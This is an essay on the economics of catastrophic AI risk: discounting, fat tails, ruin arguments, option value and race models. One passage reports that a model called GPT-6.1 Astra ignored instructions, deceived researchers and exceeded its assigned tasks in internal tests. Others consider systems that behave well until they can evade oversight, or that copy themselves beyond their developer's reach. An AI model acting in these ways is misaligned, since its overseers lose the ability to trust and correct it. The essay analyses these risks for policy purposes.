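Before issuing a major regulation, American agencies estimate its costs and benefits under Circular A-4, a guide from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB rewrote the guide in November 2023, but in an executive order the White House (2025) told it to revoke the new version and reinstate the one from September 2003. Cordes (2026), who helped review the 2023 text, confirms in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that OMB rescinded it, so the 2003 version is in force.

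The choice of version matters a lot for catastrophes. The 2003 guide has agencies discount future effects at 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 guide used 2%, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A $1 trillion loss a century from now counts as $138 billion today at 2%, $52 billion at 3% and only about $1.2 billion at 7%. The 2023 guide also recommended a global perspective, while the 2003 guide focuses on effects on people in the United States. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an agency that counts only American deaths in a worldwide catastrophe will have an action threshold about 24 times higher than one that counts all deaths.

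Neither test would normally delay an emergency order. The executive order behind the American system lets agencies act first when there is no time for the usual review. A cost-benefit test is more likely to affect rules written in advance, such as a requirement that companies be able to shut their systems down. The people writing those rules still need to estimate the loss.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

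Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some hazards a cost-benefit estimate may have no stable value. He wrote about global warming, but his reasoning applies to any hazard whose scale people have to infer from limited experience.

Let c be people's future consumption, net of damage, as a multiple of today's. A disaster that destroys 99% of consumption leaves c = 0.01. An extra dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and economists commonly assume that its value, the marginal utility of consumption, is c to the power −η, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, someone reduced to a tenth of today's consumption values an extra dollar 100 times as much as someone at today's level.

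Weitzman then asks how much people today should give up to provide one extra, certain unit of consumption in the future. With y as the natural logarithm of c, the answer is

$$E[M] = \beta\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y}f(y)\,dy$$

Here M is the sacrifice that would be worthwhile if the future were known, and E[M] is its average over all possible futures. The factor β, slightly below 1, allows for impatience. f(y) is the relative probability of each outcome, and the term in front of it is the marginal utility of consumption in that outcome.

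If f(y) is a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known spread s, the integral has a finite value, β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2). Economists use this result all the time. But people don't know the spread of outcomes for a hazard they have barely experienced, so they have to estimate it from n past observations and whatever they believed beforehand. Weitzman represents the earlier belief by making a spread of s less plausible in proportion to s to the power k. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into

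$$f(y) \propto \left[1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{n v}\right]^{-(n+k)/2}$$

where v is the variance in the observations. This curve, called Student's t-distribution, looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become unlikely only slowly as they grow worse.

Suppose that n + k is 20 and η is 2. Far out in the tail, doubling the distance from the centre makes an outcome about a million times less likely. Going from 1% of today's consumption to 0.01% roughly doubles the distance but raises marginal utility only 10,000-fold, so probability shrinks faster than marginal utility grows. The next doubling takes consumption to one hundred-millionth of today's and raises marginal utility 100-million-fold. From there on, marginal utility grows faster than probability shrinks, and the integral is infinite. More data would move the crossover further into the tail,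 but no finite amount would prevent it.

Taken literally, this means people should give up everything they have for one more unit of future consumption. When η is above 1, the expected loss is also infinite, and the action threshold falls to zero.

Weitzman does not take the infinity literally. He removes it by assuming that everyone dies if consumption falls below a minimum D, which he calculates from a number λ, the value that society places on its own survival:

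$$D(\lambda) = \left[1+(\eta-1)\lambda\right]^{-1/(\eta-1)}$$

With η at 2, a λ of 100 years' consumption, which is roughly what studies find for one person's life, gives a minimum of about 1% of today's consumption. A λ of 1,000 gives about 0.1%. The dismal theorem is the statement that

$$\lim_{\lambda\to\infty}E[M\mid\lambda] = +\infty$$

The sacrifice is finite for any given λ, but it grows without limit as λ increases. Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 makes marginal utility in the worst outcome about 100 times larger. Nobody has a good way to choose between those two values, let alone rule out 10,000.

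Weitzman argues that having to guess at a disaster's probability is a reason to take it seriously now, because uncertainty about the spread of outcomes is what makes the tail fat. Many people's instinct is to set such disasters aside until scientists have better numbers. Weitzman puts the chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 20°C at about 1%, and admits that this is a crude guess.

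He allows one exception, for cases where there is strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited. Nuclear engineers have this knowledge about reactors, but nobody has it about an AI system that can copy itself.

### Replies to Weitzman

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the infinity arises only if the distribution has a fat enough tail and marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay almost any price to remove a tiny chance of losing everything, and real people and governments don't behave like that.

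The example with η at 2 supports his point. For someone who now lives on $40,000 a year, one hundred-millionth of today's consumption is 0.04 cents a year. That person would have starved long before consumption fell that far. The infinite loss comes entirely from counting further drops in consumption as worse when it is already too low for anyone to survive.

Robert Pindyck made the same objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) and took it further. If marginal utility has an upper limit, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail. Under some assumptions, a thin-tailed distribution then justifies more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may make moderately bad outcomes more likely.

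Losses with a fat tail can still have a finite average. Suppose that an accident costs at least $1 billion and that the chance of its costing more than $x billion is x to the power −α. If α is 2, the average loss is $2 billion, and accidents costing over $1 trillion contribute only a thousandth of it. If α is 1.1, the average is $11 billion, and half of it comes from accidents costing over $1 trillion, although only one accident in 2,000 is that bad. A cost-benefit test is still possible in the second case, but accidents that large may never have happened, and an analyst who left them out as too speculative would halve the estimate.

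Extinction can also be a finite loss. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, sets this out in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). Economists measure social welfare by adding up the value of people's consumption in every future year:

$$W = E\int_0^{\infty}e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

The first factor discounts later years at a rate ρ, u is the value of consumption c in year t, and S is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession lowers c for a while, but extinction sets S to zero permanently. If the discounted value of the future is finite, humanity's loss cannot exceed it.

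These replies refute the claim that the expected loss is infinite, and with it the idea that any chance of an AI catastrophe justifies any sacrifice. Weitzman's more modest point still holds. He noted, before his critics did, that removing the infinity leaves a very large number whose size depends on an assumption nobody can check. Before an official can run a cost-benefit test on AI extinction, somebody has to decide how large a loss extinction would be.

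### More than one catastrophe

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis evaluates each project separately and approves it if its benefits exceed its costs. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this method can give the wrong answer when the projects are large. Paying to avert one catastrophe makes people poorer, so the next payment is a greater sacrifice. Averting several catastrophes is also worth less than the sum of what people would have paid to avert each alone.

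Take five possible catastrophes, and suppose that people would give up 20% of their consumption for good to be rid of any one of them, while averting each costs 15%. Every project passes when an analyst looks at it alone. In Martin and Pindyck's model the benefits add up while the costs multiply, in the following way when η is 2. For each project the benefit is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and paying for it multiplies the burden by 1/0.85, or about 1.18. Averting m catastrophes gives a score of

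$$V(m) = \frac{1+0.25m}{1.18^m}$$

where a higher score is better and doing nothing scores 1. The score is about 1.06 for one catastrophe, 1.08 for two and 1.07 for three. For all five it is just under 1, which is slightly worse than averting none, because people would have only 44% of their consumption left. Society should avert two and live with the other three.

Whether measures are tested separately or together matters little for a single emergency shutdown. A shutdown costing $10 billion would take about 0.01% of the world's yearly output, far too little to change what governments can afford to spend on pandemics. The choice matters much more for a permanent halt to AI development. Anyone who proposes such a halt along with similar measures for synthetic biology and nuclear weapons can't justify the package by showing that each measure passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

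### The ruin argument

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, and four colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for some hazards, which they call ruin problems. A gambler who loses a tenth of his money can win it back, but one who loses everything has to stop playing. If people keep taking a constant risk of ruin, ruin eventually becomes almost certain.

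If the chance of ruin is p a year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of ruin within n years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 1% over ten years, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. The council that grits its roads can rely on averages because other winters follow a bad one, but extinction leaves no later years to make up for the loss.

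Taleb and colleagues would forbid only activities whose harm could be irreversible and spread through the whole system. They applied this rule to genetically modified crops, which many biologists think was a mistake, but exempted small-scale nuclear power because they considered its damage local. Some of the best-known defenders of strong precaution therefore agree that reactors call for ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Their disagreement with people who draw a general rule from Fukushima is limited to hazards that can spread.

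Repeating a small risk makes it unacceptable when the risk stays about the same and people have a safer option. For example, about 99% of the alarms from the monitor described earlier are false. An official who ignores each alarm for that reason will ignore about 37 in ten years, with a 29% chance that at least one is real.

Repeating a risk does much less harm if the risk shrinks. If it starts at 0.1% a year and falls by a tenth every year, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 1%, no matter how many years pass. This could describe AI if developers learn to control each generation of systems faster than the systems become dangerous, but the danger could just as easily grow faster than developers learn to control it. The argument from repetition also doesn't count against a risk that people take only once, or one that they would only exchange for another. A ban on everything with a tiny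 chance of ruin would also face Sunstein's paralysis objection.

Cost-benefit analysis can also handle ruin if L includes everything that people would have enjoyed afterwards. The expected loss from each exposure is then pL, as in the threshold formula, and the analysis fails only if it treats a small p as zero. Accounting for other extinction risks can also reduce L. If humanity faces an unavoidable 0.1% risk of extinction every year, it can expect to last about 1,000 years, so a disaster today destroys about 1,000 expected years rather than an endless future. The ruin argument is a good reason to judge a policy by its total risk over many years, but comparing risks still makes sense.

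### What economists get when they try it on AI

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has built a model in which society chooses how many times to take a risk of ruin. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the following year, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a chance δ of killing everyone in each year that people use it. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

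$$\delta \cdot v(c) \leq g$$

where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans today, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, and eventually more growth is no longer worth the danger.

| Yearly risk | Risk aversion η | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
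|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The bottom row follows because 2% times 6 is 12%, which is more than the 10% growth. Jones describes both yearly risks as completely made up, yet raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the advice from using AI for 40 years to never starting. When the yearly risk is 1%, the answer depends mostly on η. Becoming richer always brings a worthwhile gain if η is 1, but if η is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good wealth can make life, so even infinite consumption doesn't justify much danger.

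Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a one-off gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3% and η at 1.5, they find the gamble worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. That threshold rises to 45% if η is 1 and falls to 0.00115%, or one in 87,000, if η is 2. Changing η within the range that economists use therefore changes the threshold by a factor of about 40,000.

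Part of that range comes from an easily missed assumption that any such model has to make about how bad death is compared with poverty. Jones bases his on evidence about what Americans pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner use a utility function under which extinction is exactly as bad as everybody living on one unit of consumption a year. Their results fit a starting consumption level of about 47,000 units. At that level, with η at 1.5, a year of life is worth over 400 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. Using six in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to roughly 15%, and the one-in-87,000 figure to about 8%. The 0.28% result is therefore much weaker evidence for extreme caution than it seems.

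Both models leave out the lives AI could save by curing diseases. This could matter more than growth, because the value of those lives doesn't fade as people get richer. Suppose people discount the future at 1% a year and face a 1% yearly chance of dying, and AI would halve that chance. Their combined rate would fall from 2% to 1.5%, making the future worth a third more to them, and a 25% chance of immediate death would exactly cancel the gain. Jones gives the same 25% as the risk worth taking if AI halves mortality. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers only the interests of people alive now, and concludes that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In many of its scenarios, the best course is to develop powerful AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. People who count future generations have much more to lose from a catastrophe, so they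 should accept far less risk.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones also asks what society should pay for safety if AI is coming anyway. Jones starts from the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (around $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response.

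How much to spend then depends on what the money achieves. Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove half of this avoidable risk. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would still leave a risk of 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP a year. If a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the avoidable risk, it falls to 7.2%.

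Below a certain point, the best spending is nothing at all. This happens when

$$\xi \times T \times WTP < 1$$

where ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, in years of GDP. In the main example this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Cutting the initial risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces it to 0.3, and then even the first dollar is a waste. Jones ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the runs gave zero.

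Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that a 1% chance of doom is enough to justify economically large measures, and that nobody has to believe the chance is 90% to support action. In the model, that is true only if the measures work, so an expensive research programme that achieves nothing fails the test however high the risk. Nobody has measured ξ, the effectiveness of such measures, which plays much the same part as e in the threshold formula, the share of the loss that an action averts.

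As Jones points out, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending to reduce catastrophic risk, even if it gives no weight to future generations. Cutting each American's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 lives on average in a population of 340 million, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life. This argument, too, depends on whether a programme could achieve that reduction.

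### The price of a life

The $10 million in these calculations is the value of a statistical life. Researchers derive it from what people pay to avoid small risks, so it isn't the amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. If 1,000 people will each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of death, together they will pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

Multiplying this figure up to extinction raises several problems. Most people couldn't pay the $5 million that the method assigns to a 50% risk. The $100 quadrillion loss used earlier is more than 800 times the world's yearly output of about $120 trillion, and it values every life at an amount that only rich countries pay. If people everywhere valued their lives at the same multiple of income as Americans do, the loss would be about $14 quadrillion, and the action threshold for the $10 billion shutdown would rise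 from one in five million to about one in 700,000. That calculation is open to the same objection about income as the J-value.

Other omissions make the figure too low. Someone who takes a dangerous job for higher wages expects friends and children to survive, so the extra pay doesn't account for their deaths. It also leaves out people who haven't been born yet. When Jones adds a future population only as large as today's, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

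How far to go in that direction is an ethical choice, which discounting can easily hide. Leigh points out in the Australian Treasury lecture that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today outweighs eight billion lives 500 years from now, a conclusion few people would defend if asked directly.

### Disasters that did not happen

Cost-benefit tests also depend on records of past emergencies, and successful precautions distort those records. Suppose officials act on 100 warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, and their response prevents nine disasters in ten. Without a response, about ten disasters would have occurred, but the record contains only one. A researcher who ignores the effect of the response will put the chance of disaster at 1%. If acting is worthwhile only above 5%, the researcher will advise officials to stop responding, even though the response works.

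The Covid comparison understates the danger that people faced without precautions, because its 0.3% mortality risk is drawn from deaths that occurred despite them. The year 2000 computer bug is harder to interpret. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that couldn't handle the new date, very little broke, and many people decided that there had been no real threat. The repairs might explain why so little broke, but countries that did far less also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least some of the spending was unnecessary. Without such a comparison, defenders of any precaution can claim that it worked whenever no disaster follows.

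Human extinction cannot appear in the historical record because nobody would be left to write it down. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a town's record of never having flooded.

This problem largely doesn't affect the Fukushima findings. Evacuating residents had no effect on what the reactors released, so researchers could measure the contamination in empty towns and work out the dose people would have received by staying. The emergency work at the plant is different, because without it the release might have been much larger. An AI shutdown resembles the work at the plant, because stopping the hazard also removes most of the evidence of what it would have done. Engineers could test a saved copy of the system in isolation, but good behaviour there wouldn't prove the shutdown was a mistake.

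## Irreversible harm and the value of keeping options open

In the calculations so far, officials decide once, but many real decisions can be revised. An official who leaves an AI system running can often shut it down next week with better information, and one who shuts it down can often restart it. When only one of two choices can be reversed, that choice is worth more than its average result, because people can still change it after learning more. Economists call this extra worth option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently.

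### A redwood forest

Arrow and Fisher imagined authorities who must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to logging, as Sunstein (2008) recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Because a virgin forest can't be restored once it is cleared, only preserving it lets the authorities choose again later.

Suppose that the timber is worth $100 million today and would be worth $80 million in ten years, after allowing for the delay. Left standing, the forest will turn out to be worth either $20 million or $160 million, with equal chances, and ecologists will know which in ten years' time. In millions of dollars, the choices are:

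| | Forest proves ordinary | Forest proves valuable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preserve for ever | 20 | 160 | 90 |
| Wait, then decide | 80 | 160 | 120 |

Waiting for the ecologists' answer is worth $120 million on average, because the loggers then go ahead only if the forest proves ordinary. The option value is $30 million, the difference between waiting and preserving the forest without that answer. An official who compares only logging now, worth $100 million, with preserving the forest for ever, worth $90 million, will log. Henry showed that officials who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible step too often, and this official makes that mistake.

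Fisher later set out three conditions under which a reversible choice should be credited with this extra value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time will probably reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. People who appeal to option value tend to forget the second condition. If the ecologists have only a one-in-three chance of settling the question, waiting is worth $100 million, no better than logging. Anyone who wants to wait for more evidence about an AI system therefore needs some reason to expect that the evidence will come.

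### Sunstein's principle

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) uses option value to advise regulators, in what he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should take precautions now, or sometimes spend money, to keep the option of preventing it later. The American judge Richard Posner applied this reasoning to climate change, arguing that modest cuts in emissions now would make it cheaper to stop or slow the warming later.

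Sunstein admits that in one sense every loss is irreversible, since someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. The principle requires a narrower definition, because even losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, and a loss that minor doesn't call for a special principle. Human extinction is irreversible under both of the two narrower definitions. Economists call a choice irreversible if it gives up flexibility, as logging the forest does. Environmentalists often mean the loss of something with no real substitute, such as a species. People still decide how much to spend on saving a species, but they don't think of it as interchangeable with the money.

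A choice can also become irreversible in practice while people are still physically able to undo it. In a 1989 environmental case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, pointed out that officials are less likely to tear down a project the closer it is to completion. He thought courts should consider this when deciding whether to halt work pending a study of the environmental effects. The same could happen with AI. A hospital that has reorganised its wards around an AI scheduling system and let its schedulers go can still switch the system off, but it becomes less likely to do so every month.

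### When the precaution is irreversible

Robert Pindyck, whose objections to Weitzman are discussed above, has long studied the opposite case, in which the investment is irreversible. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), he and Avinash Dixit explain that a firm that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait for news about demand, and can't recover most of the cost if the news is bad. The firm should therefore build only if the expected profit exceeds the cost by enough to make up for losing the option to wait.

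Many precautions are investments of this kind. A power company that replaces its coal plants to reduce emissions can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. If it replaces them with nuclear plants, it also creates waste that lasts for thousands of years. Sunstein concludes that regulators usually face irreversible losses on several sides, and cites American courts that faced the same problem. The courts generally favoured halting projects that threatened the environment, except where a halt would also do irreparable environmental damage. An order against a logging road, for example, could stop foresters from removing diseased trees before the infection spread.

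Long-term relocation after Fukushima was a precaution of this kind. Few of Futaba's residents went back. They had found jobs and schools elsewhere, and shops and clinics had closed, so lifting the evacuation order did not restore the life people had had there. Naraha reopened years earlier, and most of its residents returned. It was also less contaminated, but the comparison suggests that the option of going home loses value with each year away.

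Once the release at Fukushima was over, residents who stayed could still leave later, and waiting added little risk. At 20 mSv a year, another month of waiting for better measurements would have added about one in 12,000 to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. The value of keeping options open therefore supports the overreaction lesson at Fukushima, but for the same reason it may count against the lesson when waiting is the irreversible step.

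### What people can and can't undo in AI

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it from every user within hours. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. A developer also can't recall a system that has copied itself to computers beyond the developer's reach. Investigators might track down some of the copies, so this is partly a question of how hard reversal would be, but nobody could be sure of finding them all.

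Deaths are irreversible, but the survivors of a disaster that kills many people may still be able to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates such disasters from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without an accident. People who hand decisions to AI systems aren't disempowered while they can still take those decisions back, but Breyer's point about half-built projects suggests that they may lose that ability before anyone notices.

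Delaying a launch is much easier to undo. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned an October launch and expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI lost some sales and its customers lost some useful work, but the company kept the model and could have released it later if further work had fixed the problems. In November it launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead.

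The delay therefore did little harm and kept OpenAI's options open. A mistaken launch would have been harder to correct than an unnecessary delay, but much easier than publishing the weights, because OpenAI could have withdrawn the model from its own servers. Withdrawing it would not have undone anything the model had already done.

### Rivals and the value of one developer's delay

In the forest example, nobody else can cut down the trees while the owner waits, but AI developers have rivals. In December 2026, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If one developer holds back a dangerous ability for a year, the world may gain only those few months before anyone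 can download a model with a similar ability. A delay helps more when the problem is specific to one model, as GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptions may have been, because rivals may not reproduce it.

Competition also gives the developer a reason not to wait. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) applies the theory of investment options to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the standard theory, a firm waits longer when a mistake would cost more. Tan argues that this doesn't hold when everyone in the race would suffer from the same catastrophe.

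A simplified version shows why. Two developers are racing. The first to deploy wins a prize V if its system is safe, and the other gets a smaller prize S. With probability p, the system causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. A developer who expects its rival to deploy if it waits compares

$$[(1-p)V-pD]-[(1-p)S-pD]=(1-p)(V-S)$$

D cancels out, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. If V is 100, S is 0, p is 10% and D is 1,000, deploying is worth −10 on average and waiting is worth −100, so both developers race even though each expects a loss. If D is 10,000, deploying is worth −910 and waiting −1,000, and they still race. Tan calls the conditions under which developers race at an expected loss the "suicide region". A larger D makes deploying a losing choice in more cases without deterring it in any, so the region grows with D. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters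 won't slow the race, because the prize for winning remains.

This result assumes that the rival will certainly deploy and that its system will be just as dangerous. Suppose instead that the rival might also hold back, in which case nobody gains or loses anything. Waiting is then the better choice only if the chance of that is above 90% when D is 1,000, or above 9% when D is 10,000. So the prospect of a large enough catastrophe does restrain developers, provided each sees a modest chance that the other will wait. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose work Tan discusses, found that cooperation can be stable when the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they model the choice before the race has started, whereas in Tan's model a rival's acceleration is already the default.

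OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during fierce competition, which doesn't fit the most pessimistic reading of the race model. But this is weak evidence about what a developer would do a month away from AGI, because Astra was one product in a series and nobody expected it to win the race outright.

Tan suggests two ways to close the region. Governments could make developers liable for the harm they would do to everyone, or 2D in a two-player game, or developers could agree in advance to share the prize. No court could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan expects the threat of liability to deter developers anyway, because they can't know beforehand that a failure would be total. Sharing the prize doesn't depend on collecting damages, and a developer who isn't sure its system is safe would lose less by waiting.

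### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Waiting has option value only if people learn something while they wait. Economists who have modelled the introduction of AI disagree about how this learning happens, and whether they recommend going slowly depends largely on their view of it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that time alone teaches. A new technology raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming, however few of them use the technology. If a disaster does come, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. In the version they use for their example, an industry should switch when

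$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where Q is output with the new technology (N) or the old one (O). On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the industry would be stuck. The bracketed term is the lasting loss from being stuck, where δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and the two g's are growth rates.

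Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that AI is dangerous. They assume that, if it is, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive and leaves half of the industries that have adopted AI unable to switch back. If no disaster happens, the chance that AI is dangerous falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best plan in their model is to adopt AI first in the industries where it could do the least damage, and to speed up adoption later. Under this plan, every industry has adopted AI after about 40 years if it raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and after almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

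The surprising result that a more productive technology should spread more slowly comes partly from their assumption that a more capable technology does more damage. It also depends heavily on the discount rate. At the 4% rate they use, a lasting loss counts for about 71 times its first-year size when growth is 2.6%, and 500 times when growth is 3.8%. The 60-year figure is therefore largely a result of 3.8% being so close to 4%. They warn that nobody knows the true values of these parameters, and the general advice to start slowly is much more reliable than either number.

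Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only through use. His model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a damage d that is larger than b. The chance that regulators notice the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI. If they can reverse the decision, introducing AI everywhere is worthwhile when

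$$b-\mu d+\beta(1-\mu)b>0$$

where μ is the probability that AI is harmful and β is the weight on the second period. The last term is the benefit of carrying on after the first period has shown AI to be safe. Suppose that b is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9. The best share of the economy to open to AI in the first period is then:

| Probability of harm | Nobody learns anything | Use teaches, reversible | Use teaches, irreversible |
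|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the chance of harm is 35%, regulators who can reverse their decision should introduce AI everywhere, even though they expect a net loss in the first period. If they can't reverse it, the prospect of learning leads optimists to keep AI out of part of the economy until they know more, and leads moderate pessimists to accept a limited trial that they would otherwise reject.

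Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the harm. Researchers can find out in a laboratory whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon, but not what ten years of AI tutors will do to schools, because that depends on how millions of pupils and teachers adapt. Gans uses education as an example and argues that careful testing in advance could delay AI that does no harm. Laboratory learning also requires somebody to do the research, so a pause during which nobody studies the system has the drawbacks of waiting without the option value.

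### Failures that leave no second trial

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the broader case for learning from use in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which experts try to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the ability to recover from dangers that nobody predicted. He objected to what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until it has been shown to be safe. He argued that people discover many dangers only by running into them, and that a society that forbids small mistakes never learns to cope with larger ones. He accepted anticipation for well-understood dangers that people have good reason to expect.

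Fukushima partly supports Wildavsky. Planners had anticipated radiation but had thought much less about what a long bus journey would do to a bedridden patient. Much of what they now know about evacuating nursing homes comes from the deaths of such patients. It was a terrible way to learn, but people survived to use the lesson, so the next evacuation can be better.

Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can act on what they learn. In Gans's model, regulators reach the second period whatever happens in the first, and Acemoglu and Lensman likewise assume that half the industries can switch back after a disaster. Neither model covers extinction or lasting loss of control. Gans is mainly concerned with familiar harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. If a first failure killed everyone, nobody could use the information it provided, and the case for learning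 about AI's risks by using it everywhere would lose its main support.

Small trials limit the harm from a fault when the damage grows with the number of users, as Gans assumes, because a few users can discover the fault before everyone has it. A harmful AI tutor used in one school in a hundred does about a hundredth of the damage it would do if every school used it. But limiting a system that can copy itself to 1% of the economy could leave most of the danger in place, because one copy in one company might be enough to start a loss of control.

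Wildavsky's approach therefore suits the great majority of AI failures, including serious ones, as long as they stay local and people can repair the damage. When a failure might be irreversible, developers have to learn before release, from tests or from milder failures of the same kind. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra caught deception before customers had the model. But tests can miss problems, and nobody knows whether milder failures will always come before an irreversible one. If a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly, its early record will make it look safer than it is.

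People can also preserve options by preparing for a mistake. Gans recommends funding several ways of building AI, even if one dominates the market, because regulators who discover a fault in the dominant design will otherwise have nothing to switch to. That advice is useful whether people learn about faults in laboratories or through use.

### The deaths that delay could cause

People die while others wait for safer AI, and those deaths are irreversible too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasizes this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age and disease. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to having risky surgery for a fatal illness.

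The simplest version of the argument asks whether to launch now or never. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

which holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

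Counting only expected years of life would justify a plan that was certain to kill 96% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years, since that averages 56 years each. Most people would call the plan monstrous. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and he presents the calculation as one component of a wider view. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

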